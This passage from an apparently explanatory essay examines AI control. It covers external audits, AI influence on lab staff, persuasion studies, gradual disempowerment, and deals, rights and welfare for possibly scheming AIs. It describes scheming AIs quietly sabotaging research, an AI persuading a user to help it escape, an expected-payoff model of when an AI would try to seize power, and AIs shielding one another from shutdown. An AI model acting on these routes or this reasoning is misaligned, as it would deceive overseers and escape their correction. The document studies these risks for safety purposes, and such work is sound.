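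Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company for access, and people who work beside a team for months tend to adopt its view of what is normal. Evaluators also add little if they can report a dangerous run only to the managers who decided to continue it. They are more useful if they can go to a regulator or the public, because ignoring an alert then becomes riskier for the company. In the earlier example, raising L from $100 million to $500 million would lower the point at which the company should stop from 20% to 4%.

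External review of a written safety case is a narrower check. Anthropic's policy covers how it selects external reviewers, what access they have and what their review should contain. A good reviewer could notice that a company had overstated how much of its monitoring a red team had attacked, an error Anthropic had to correct in April 2026. The reviewer would be much less likely to learn that staff had dismissed an alert the week before.

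Legally required audits have two advantages over voluntary ones. A company can't cancel them when they become inconvenient, and its competitors have to bear the same cost. A state that keeps a register of approved auditors can also remove those that do poor work. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings that would make the company end the contract.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and there is no agreed way to verify that f is below 1%. They would do better to check how the company runs its controls day to day, starting with monitoring coverage and the response to serious alerts. A decline in any of these would be an early sign that a safety case was going out of date, although good results would not prove that a system is safe.

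Laws can share the weakness of the company safety policies they draw on. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If a law requires only that a company publish a safety policy and follow it, the company can comply by writing a weaker policy.

Penalties can also backfire. If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, it saves money by monitoring less. A law would have to require monitoring as well as punish the company for ignoring the results.

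The White House accord of September 2026 partly addresses Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because six companies signed it. But it is voluntary, so a signatory that found the terms too burdensome could leave for the reasons Anthropic gave in February.

Even a strict audit would usually come too late to stop a particular attack, and so would a lawsuit. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face. During an attack, only the company's staff could order a halt, unless a law or contract gave someone outside the company that authority.

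## What does control miss about the way AI systems influence people and institutions?

The staff who would have to stop a dangerous AI also work with it all day. They ask it for advice, read its explanations of experiments and discuss with it what to try next. Over several months this could change what they consider dangerous, even if the AI never does anything a monitor would flag.

Kulveit raised this problem in the discussion below *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. He expects AIs to have a lot of influence inside AI companies even with safety measures, partly because staff will have long and meaningful conversations about alignment with internal models. He thinks this influence will leave the companies "somewhat aligned to their AIs", even as developers try to align the AIs with their own aims.

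If Kulveit is right, many safeguards are weaker than they look. He thinks the more important line of defence may be the one between the company and the rest of the world, where people haven't spent months working with the model.

He also described a deliberate version, in which a rogue AI might convince a powerful user that it is extremely useful to them in particular, and that safety rules are holding it back or the company may delete it. The user might then help it escape.

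Ryan Greenblatt saw no reason why control couldn't cover ordinary influence as a special case. He was less worried about such influence than Kulveit, but thought evaluators should ask whether AIs could be leading people astray in harmful ways. He also thought developers could probably do better than they would by default. Kulveit answered that this would not be easy to evaluate.

Kulveit's answer is strong. When a red team tries to steal a file, the criterion for success is clear. To find out whether an AI has misled researchers, a company needs to know the right conclusion, or at least what the researchers would have concluded without the AI. Suppose staff would approve half of all borderline safety decisions on their own, and the AI's advice raises that to 55%. Even if the company knew the 50% figure exactly, it would need about 780 comparable decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting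 the difference by the usual statistical standard. A company makes far fewer decisions than that about whether to release a model.

### How much of the work AI already leads

Anthropic has published figures on how far its staff rely on its models. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

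The figures are rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic worked them out from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

An AI that leads a task makes many small choices about which approach to try first, when to give up and which results to put in the summary. The supervisor can overrule any of these choices, but mostly sees the options the AI presents. Supervisors are also short of time. By June, human code review had become the bottleneck for Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

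Anthropic monitors its agents heavily. About 30,000 work on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checks every action before it goes ahead. In August the monitor blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which is about 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those go to a person. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

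Mint reports that Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch slow-developing behaviour across several agents as well as immediate threats, so Greenblatt is right that control can extend beyond sudden attacks. But the published figures count what agents did, not how often a researcher dropped an idea because of how Claude had summarised a result.

### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on AI's ability to change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about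 something unrelated to politics. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had cash incentives, and most had time to prepare. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
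| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was reliably higher than the AI's.

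In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion look less reliable, but doesn't refute it, because their prediction concerned people acting against their own interests.

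The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry most about AIs that can do things no human team could do or understand, and this AI was not superhuman in that sense. Limiting how much an AI can write when it advises staff on an important decision might therefore be a useful safeguard. But it would also make the AI less useful to the company, since fast, detailed answers are a large part of what staff want from it.

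The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. Safety researchers should be harder to sway because they know much more about their subject than most survey participants know about policy, but the AI's lead was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

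The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. These results are reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger, but staff at an AI company talk to the same model every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

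The study also shows how far Greenblatt's proposal could go. A company could randomly assign some staff to discuss a question with the AI and others to work without it, then compare their answers to see whether the AI changed what people concluded. This would be harder than the Oxford researchers' task, because they had told the AI which side to argue for and knew what to measure.

### When everyone asks the same model

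An AI can weaken a group's judgement without trying to persuade anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, point out that people who consult the same model tend to produce similar arguments. They connect this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent.

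Suppose eleven reviewers decide by majority whether a new model is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all instead follow the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each reviewer is more accurate, but the group is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. A company that tested its reviewers individually would wrongly conclude that the AI had improved its decisions.

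The same problem affects Kulveit's second line of defence. Regulators, auditors and journalists can correct a company's mistakes only if they don't make the same mistakes, but many will use models from the same few companies. A newspaper's rivals can point out its errors in public, but conversations with an AI are private, so a slant that appears in millions of them is harder to notice.

### Institutions that no longer need people

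Kulveit and several other researchers extended the argument to the whole of society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently without any AI seeking power in a coordinated way. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
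2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread.
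6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to influence what happens or even to secure their basic needs.

The second step is the most original. People rarely notice that being needed gives them influence, because every society so far has needed them.

Companies need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend as customers. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies that replace staff with AI can expand by buying computing power, and they avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to employing people. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one,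 AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats some reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them. This need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing the population and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble these states.

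Culture used to depend on people to carry it, so a belief system that destroyed its believers died out with them. AIs can produce and spread ideas without human believers, so even an ideology hostile to people could survive. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona. Accounts of its behaviour spread online and got into the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit had suggested in his exchange with Greenblatt that rogue AI characters might move between models in roughly this way.

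Kulveit and colleagues think that using one social system to correct another, such as government to correct the economy, can just move the problem. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. That protects people from poverty, but it also makes them depend on the government for income when the government no longer depends on them for taxes.

### A country in which every AI obeys

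This could happen even if no AI disobeys. In a hypothetical country, taxes on people's wages and spending at first supply 80% of the government's revenue, and taxes on company profits supply the rest. If half the workforce goes on strike, the government loses about 40% of its revenue, so ministers have to listen to the strikers.

Over the next fifteen years, each organisation gives its AI a reasonable task. Companies ask how to cut costs, and the AI correctly tells them to replace staff. The finance ministry asks which spending brings the lowest return, and the AI truthfully says it is adult education, because few people who complete it now find work. The police ask how to prevent disorder within the law, and protests become easier to contain. A broadcaster asks for the programmes people will watch longest, and the AI provides them.

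Taxes on people's wages and spending now supply only 20% of the government's revenue. The same strike would cost the government 10% of its revenue instead of 40%, and ministers could wait it out. Citizens have also become less able to organise a strike, and fewer have the education to dispute the ministry's figures.

None of these AIs lied, escaped or exceeded its permissions. Each would have passed a control evaluation, and the monitoring logs would show nothing wrong. In the earlier formula for risk, p is zero and all of the danger is in r. Aligning the AIs better with what their operators want would not have helped either. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that society can drift away from what people want while each AI follows its instructions.

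The example does assume that voters let all this happen. Whether they would is one of the main disagreements about the argument.

### Being in control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask whether people are in control of the things they care about, such as having enough food. Most writers on the subject use "control" to mean people's ability to constrain an AI. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably.

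On this account, a person or group must meet four requirements to be in control. It must be able to set goals and change them. It must be able to keep observing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting until it reaches the goal. It must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the parts of any system it uses must pursue compatible goals.

In the invented country, citizens can still form goals, such as getting adult education back. But they learn about the world from programmes chosen to hold their attention, and strikes, their strongest means of acting, have lost most of their power. The ministries also pursue their own goals, which no longer match what citizens want.

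The definition also clarifies Kulveit's worry about laboratories. If a safety team asks its AI which problem to work on and accepts every suggestion, the team may succeed at everything it attempts and still have stopped setting its own goals. Watching how the team makes choices might reveal this, though measuring its results would not. Even then, a team that thinks about good advice before following it looks much the same as one that follows it without thinking.

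Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control in this sense without an AI gaining it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how this could happen to a public agency that has to consider comments on a proposed rule. Writing a comment used to take some effort, which kept the number manageable. Suppose 4,000 people write in and the agency's staff can read up to 5,000 comments. If campaigners then use AI to send another 96,000 plausible comments, staff can read only 5% of the total, and people lose a way of influencing the rule.

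This definition's breadth is also its weakness. Chin and colleagues accept that people could lose some degree of control, in their sense, well before superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. Their definition helps identify what has failed, but someone still has to judge whether the failure is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, makes the most detailed case against the paper's scenario. Its author thinks the convincing versions of that scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The author guesses that an outcome where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

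On the economy, the critic argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If they earn more than that, people can tax them. Owners would also have the money to decide what kinds of culture were worth producing. The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them.

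This argument is persuasive against the claim that everyone would lose. But the critic concedes that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, so most people could still lose their influence. Power would then be concentrated among controllers, a danger described earlier, though here nobody would have set out to seize it.

The critic also gives a stronger version of the argument, in which about twenty companies build leading AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. Businesses that let these AIs pursue their own pointless projects grow faster, and their owners adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Many people come to prefer AIs that play down the danger. More careful people keep their money and their honest advisers, but use AI less. If careful owners start with half of all wealth and grow it by 5% a year while the others grow theirs by 15%, the careful owners'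 share falls to about 14% after twenty years.

The critic doubts that AI would stay in this half-aligned state, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment during those years and would either make progress or turn out to be sabotaging the work. The outcome depends on whether AI does good alignment research when nobody can easily check it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Would loyal AIs protect people?

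An obvious remedy is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests. The critic thinks this could fix many of the political problems. Such an AI could explain a new law, spot manipulation and warn its owner that their influence was shrinking.

An AI's loyalty to individuals doesn't remove the conflict between what is good for each and what is good for all. Suppose there are 100 companies, and any company that replaces its staff with AI saves $1 million a year. Its former workers then spend less, which costs the 100 companies $3 million in total, or $30,000 each. Every company therefore gains $970,000 by replacing its staff, whatever the others do. But if all of them do it, each loses $3 million in sales and ends up $2 million worse off. A loyal and honest AI would still advise each owner to replace their staff.

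The AI might also advise the owners to agree on a limit, and the critic expects AI to make such agreements easier. The critic's argument depends on how many companies there are. If there were only two, each would bear $1.5 million of the damage it caused, so neither would gain by replacing its staff. The argument is therefore strong for a few rival governments and AI companies, but much weaker for thousands of ordinary businesses, which usually need a law to make them cooperate.

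Loyal AIs would also be unequal. One person's assistant might face thousands of copies of a stronger model working for a government or a large company. If sheer volume of argument persuades people, the side with more computing power has an advantage even if both sides' AIs are honest.

Control may also let someone other than the user decide what an AI is allowed to do. A government that oversees the safeguards could forbid AIs to help people organise against it, and an otherwise loyal assistant would then be unable to help its user when they most needed it.

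### Can law and voting hold?

People who are no longer needed as workers can still vote to tax AI companies, require human officials for certain decisions, or ban some uses of AI. Depending on resource revenue doesn't always destroy democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when governments have one less reason to listen to citizens, particularly if people build those institutions before the money arrives.

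AI could remove, all at once, several of the reasons governments depend on their people. Even oil states still need people to run their offices, courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Voters could replace the politicians without changing much. One critic replies that this would be fine, and perhaps an improvement, if the AIs were well aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The decisions might be better, but citizens would have no way to correct the system if it started to decide badly.

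Institutions can also fail in more ordinary ways. After the 2020 US election, activists without advanced AI sent so many public records requests that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that an agency can use AI to sort that many requests, but the sorting system then determines whom the agency hears from. They assume that the AIs are aligned and that people still do most of the work, so the danger they describe could arrive much sooner than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

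The critic's most practical argument is that slow problems leave time to respond. A sudden takeover might be irreversible before anyone understood it, but people could watch their own influence decline and act when they knew more. So the critic would leave most work on the problem until later.

Waiting is risky if the early signs are misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. While workers still had the power to demand protection, they would be getting richer and might see no need for it. By the time wages fell, a strike would achieve less. Voters still respond to AI, as the November 2026 ballot measures against data centres showed, but employers and governments still needed them at the time.

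### How far this counts against control

Gradual disempowerment is a poor argument against control measures. It would threaten people even if every AI were aligned with its operator, so by the same reasoning alignment research would be pointless. Advocates of control have never claimed that it would prevent gradual disempowerment. A society that is slowly losing influence to AI also has good reason to prevent a sudden takeover in the meantime.

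The argument counts against a plan that treats successful control as proof that society is safe, especially since organisations may give more work to an AI they believe is under control.

Other measures would have to deal with the slower danger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting by tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Anthropic's index is a step in this direction for one company's research, although it measures who does the work and provides little information about who sets the direction of the research. Kulveit and colleagues also call for limits on AI's influence and stronger means for people to steer institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

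Influence inside the laboratory is different because it can make control fail. A developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers record their own judgement before they consult the AI, and by including some reviewers who don't use it at all. It would be easy to check whether reviewers followed these rules, but harder to show that their judgement was still independent.

How much each of the two kinds of influence matters depends on the plan. Under Plan C, where the leading company relies on control for a few months, society has little time to change, so the main worry is how the AI affects the judgement of the company's staff. Plan A would hold AI at about the level of top human experts for ten years. That makes a sudden takeover less likely, but AI at that level could already replace a great many workers and officials. Plan A would give researchers the most time to solve alignment, but gradual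 disempowerment would also have the most time to develop.

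## Should AI systems be given reasons to cooperate as well as being restricted?

A plan that relies on control treats the AI as a possible adversary and tries to ensure that any rebellion fails. Some critics object that this approach neglects what the AI could gain by cooperating. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, says, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." A scheming AI that behaves well can expect its developer to retrain or replace it, so it may have little to lose by rebelling when it gets the chance.

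Carlsmith proposes rewarding cooperation, which means making an AI's best alternative to going rogue more attractive by the AI's own values. This could change what a scheming AI does without changing its goals. But it isn't control in the sense used here, because a reward works only if the AI wants it.

### When an AI would take the risk

Suppose an AI with unwanted goals compares trying to seize power with cooperating. Let q be its chance of success, V and F its payoffs from success and failure, and B its payoff from cooperating. It tries to seize power if

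q × V + (1 − q) × F > B

which is the same as

q > (B − F) / (V − F)

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 100 to getting around its restrictions, −10 to trying and failing, and 10 to cooperating. It tries when its chance of success is above about 18%. If a reward raises the value of cooperating to 30, it tries only when that chance is above about 36%.

| Chance of success (q) | Expected payoff from trying | If B = 10 | If B = 30 |
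|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | Tries | Tries |
| 30% | 23 | Tries | Cooperates |
| 10% | 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The reward doesn't change the AI's decision when the AI is almost sure to win, but it does if control cuts the AI's chance of winning to 30%. Control also lowers the reward needed for cooperation, since B has to exceed 89 when q, the AI's chance of winning, is 90%, but only 23 when q is 30%.

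In theory, punishment would work just as well. Lowering F from −10 to −50 raises the threshold from 18% to 40% without any reward. Carlsmith strongly opposes using punishment, partly because the AIs may have morally relevant interests. He also thinks conflicts in which powerful agents threaten each other are about the worst way the future could go, and he doesn't want people to be the first to make threats. He is more open to withholding a benefit from an AI that misbehaves. If a plumber tries to steal from you, you can refuse to pay him without trying to hurt him.

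A reward lowers f in the earlier risk formula by making a scheming AI less likely to attack. But developers run control evaluations on the assumption that the AI will attack, so the results don't reflect this benefit.

### What a deal might look like

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes the kind of deal advocates have in mind. In its scenario, an AI in 2028 wants power but knows it can't get it. The AI does most of its work properly but quietly sabotages research that might expose it. Nobody finds out, and a more capable successor takes over.

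In the proposed deal, the company gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, because an AI can't sign a contract itself. In return, the AI shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging research, points out security holes, and reveals any signals it would use to collude with other AIs. The company trains the AI on documents about the deal so that the AI knows about it when doing other work. The AI can direct some of the money once the company has checked part of what the AI did. The foundation invests most of the money until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its promises.

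The AI might accept a deal with people now because its alternatives are poor. Its successors will soon be more capable than it is and may not share its goals, and it can't negotiate with them because they don't exist yet.

Redwood Research limits the proposal to AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. On the figures above, an AI like that wouldn't try to seize power anyway. The deal is mainly a way to get evidence and honest research, which are hard to get through restrictions if the AI is hiding its aims. Both could also help with the later risk that Wentworth thinks control neglects.

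### Why the AI might refuse, or the deal might fail

One of the five difficulties Carlsmith discusses is that a sufficiently powerful AI could take whatever people offered it, and more. He therefore thinks rewards are most promising for weaker AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a LessWrong post, warns that if AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between the stage when control works so well that nobody needs a deal and the stage when no affordable deal would be enough.

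Developers also have to find out what the AI wants, which is hard when it is concealing its goals. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as computing power or some say over its future training. A developer could also promise to work out the AI's preferences later, with better tools, and compensate it then. An offer may also reveal something about the AI's motives, for example if an AI that claims only to want to help users accepts free computing power and uses it for something bizarre.

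Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish. The model may have cared about being heard, or it may have been following a pattern from its training. Researchers can measure whether an offer changes an AI's behaviour without settling whether the AI has real desires.

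Developers also have difficulty rewarding only the AIs that cooperate, because they can't tell which ones are scheming. Carlsmith proposes rewarding things that people can check. For example, an AI that admits it deliberately failed a test can prove it by doing the task. Giving benefits to every AI can also help, as long as an AI would lose them by going rogue. But an AI offered $5,000 for each proof of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence in order to be paid for it.

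Redwood Research considers credibility the main bottleneck. Carlsmith separates it into making sure that the promised reward is delivered and giving the AI enough evidence to believe that it will be. A company can easily keep a promise about how it will treat an AI next week, but it has much less control over what happens decades later, in a world that AI is changing quickly. An AI that is good at working out what is true may recognise a genuine promise.

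But developers control most of what an AI sees, and they often deceive it, for instance with fake opportunities to escape. This deception helps control, because an AI that suspects a test will expect a lower chance of success, but it also makes genuine offers harder to believe. If an AI thinks that 90% of the offers it receives are tests, a reward worth 20 points has an expected value of only 2. B then rises from 10 to 12 instead of 30, and the threshold rises from about 18% to only 20%.

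Researchers have already made AI systems offers they didn't keep. Carlsmith's understanding is that Anthropic once promised, in an experiment, to deploy a model and let it spend at least three fifths of its time coding if it revealed its true goal, but didn't follow through. Transformer reports a proposal by Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two collaborators that companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach a special tag to genuine statements, never use the tag in a test, and compensate AIs it had deceived for safety purposes. The company could still run most of its deceptive tests, but misusing the tag even once could make it worthless.

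The remaining difficulty is how large a reward to offer, since some AIs might be satisfied with much less than others. If an AI valued a small share of the world's resources nearly as much as all of them, offering it 1% might raise B from 10 to 60 and the threshold from 18% to about 64%. If its satisfaction instead grew in proportion to its share, the same 1% would raise B by only one point and the threshold to 19%. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thought easily satisfied AIs would accept so little that failing to make them a credible offer would waste a great deal of value.

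The AI that is hardest to satisfy is the one most likely to want unlimited power. Other AIs might also bid for its help, so humans would have to offer it more. No single company has the authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future.

*A taxonomy of barriers* argues that the effects of these problems multiply. A very generous offer can make up for some doubt about whether it will be paid, but no offer is large enough if the AI is certain it won't be paid. It recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying an AI immediately for verifiable evidence of misalignment. Such deals mostly avoid the problem of long-term promises, but they would appeal less to an AI with long-term ambitions.

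### What developers have done

The examples so far are modest. Besides the donation, Carlsmith counts Anthropic's work on evaluating its models' welfare and its decision to let Claude end conversations as early steps. Being able to leave a conversation may improve an AI's position slightly, but it gives a scheming AI little reason to confess.

A company that wants to be able to make deals with AIs in the future could easily do more now to prepare. Carlsmith suggests saving copies of its models so that it can compensate them later. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research wants companies to avoid training AIs to refuse deals from people they have reason to trust. Researchers interviewed by Transformer also favoured regular experiments in which the experimenters keep their promises, which would build a record that later AIs could read about in their training data.

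### Legal rights

A promise is easier to believe if a court will enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights, so the law does not require a holder to be conscious.

Salib and Goldstein argue that, without reasons to cooperate, people and AIs are likely to be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

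If AI systems had legal rights, they and humans could make many small trades that benefit both. If the prospect of continued trade adds 2 to the value of peace, each side gets 5 from keeping the peace and 4 from breaking it. An earlier version of the article says that a right not to be needlessly harmed would, on its own, have little effect on human safety. Such a right might protect an AI, but it wouldn't give either side anything to trade.

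Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. In this example, each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack, because it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. So people would still need some assurance that the AIs weren't preparing to attack, and control measures could help provide it. The argument is also weaker for a superintelligence that had little to gain from trading with people or could win without losing much.

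Rights could also undermine control. An AI that owns property can use it to buy computing power or hire people. Suppose legal rights raise B from 10 to 30, enough to deter an AI with a 30% chance of success. If the AI's new resources raise that chance to 40%, its expected payoff from trying rises to 34, which is more than B, so it tries. Carlsmith warns that rewards have to be compatible with the restrictions on an AI. A fund run by trustees is safer in this respect than property the AI can use as it likes, but it gives the AI less freedom.

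MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, notes that some US states have already moved to ban legal personhood for AI. Pan thinks deals with AI systems don't strictly require giving them rights, though rights would make the deals more enforceable over time. A foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes could hold money for an AI under a different legal arrangement, although it might be hard to find a court that would make the trustees serve the AI's interests.

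### The moral objection

The argument for rewards so far has been about human safety. But if AI systems have interests that matter morally, confining and watching them may wrong them even if it keeps people safe. Some critics think it could be a moral horror to use surveillance to extract work from huge numbers of unwilling AIs.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examined the conflict between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from harm in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier research on this conflict identified confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown, all standard tools of oversight, as things that on the face of it harm an AI. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that many safety tests work by deceiving a model about its situation. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that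 reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could also harm near-future AIs, but describes the conflict between welfare and safety as partial.

The number of AIs makes the question more serious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, finds it reasonable to give some credence to the view that existing AIs have wellbeing, and warns that there may soon be millions of AI agents. If a company runs 30,000 copies of a model and there is a 1% chance that the model's interests matter, the expected number of copies whose interests matter is 300. But because the copies are alike, the company faces something closer to a 1% chance of wronging all 30,000 and a 99% chance of wronging none.

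Long has since argued, in *Understand, align, cooperate*, that AI safety and AI welfare mostly support each other. He accepts that they sometimes conflict but thinks many of the best ways to protect AIs would also protect people. Better methods for understanding a model, for instance, could show whether it is plotting and whether it is suffering. An AI that shares its developer's aims would also have less reason to resent its work.

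The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would not accept alignment as a complete answer. *Takeaways from the Eleos conference on AI consciousness* describes his view that people shouldn't create AIs that are persons in order to align them. Like children, such AIs would have to be free to choose their own values, even values that go against our interests. On this view, an AI person that happily accepts its restrictions might have been wronged when its developer gave it those preferences. Alignment would still be acceptable for AIs that are only tools.

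### Can uncertainty justify restriction for a time?

Advocates of control can reply that nobody knows whether these AIs have moral standing or whether they are dangerous. Public health officials face a similar choice when they quarantine someone who may have a deadly disease. That person has done nothing wrong and may be healthy, but it can still be right to confine them if the danger is serious and no milder measure would work. Officials should also make the quarantine as short and comfortable as they can, and try to find out whether the person is ill.

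This reply is persuasive for dangerous AIs that already exist. Letting them go could be disastrous for people and would not obviously be good for AIs in general. In a discussion quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare, because the AI that won might have no concern for any of the others.

The quarantine comparison is weaker as a reason to build more AIs. Public health officials don't create the people they quarantine, whereas a company chooses to create its AIs and profits from their work. The report on the Eleos conference concludes that developers shouldn't create systems they will need to shut down. A company also can't keep calling its restrictions temporary if it does little to find out whether its AIs are misaligned or have interests. Under Plan A, with its ten-year delay, the restrictions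 could last a long time.

The strength of the moral objection also depends on the measure. Limiting network access does an AI very little harm unless it wants to leave, and defenders of control say their methods mostly frustrate an AI's wish to take over. Constantly deceiving an AI, or retraining it against its stated wishes, is harder to defend. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes protections that increase with the strength of the evidence that an AI has moral standing. If two measures reduce risk equally, even weak evidence would be a reason for a company to use the gentler one.

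Giving AIs too much credit is also a danger. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's concern that people who wrongly believe an AI is conscious could hamper efforts to control it. A scheming AI might encourage that belief in the staff who oversee it. AI monitors could cause a similar problem. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that an AI that considers shutdown a harm might shield another AI from it, though researchers haven't shown that this leads current models to collude.

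Rewarding AIs for cooperating doesn't settle what people owe them, because an uncooperative AI could have morally relevant interests too. *A taxonomy of barriers* points out that if an AI's wishes are extremely easy to satisfy, it may be wrong to make the AI earn their fulfillment. Meeting them unconditionally leaves a developer with less to bargain with, but it doesn't have to weaken the AI's incentive to behave, because good treatment still raises B if the AI would lose it by going rogue. A developer could therefore treat all its AIs decently and reserve extra payments for evidence and help that it can check.
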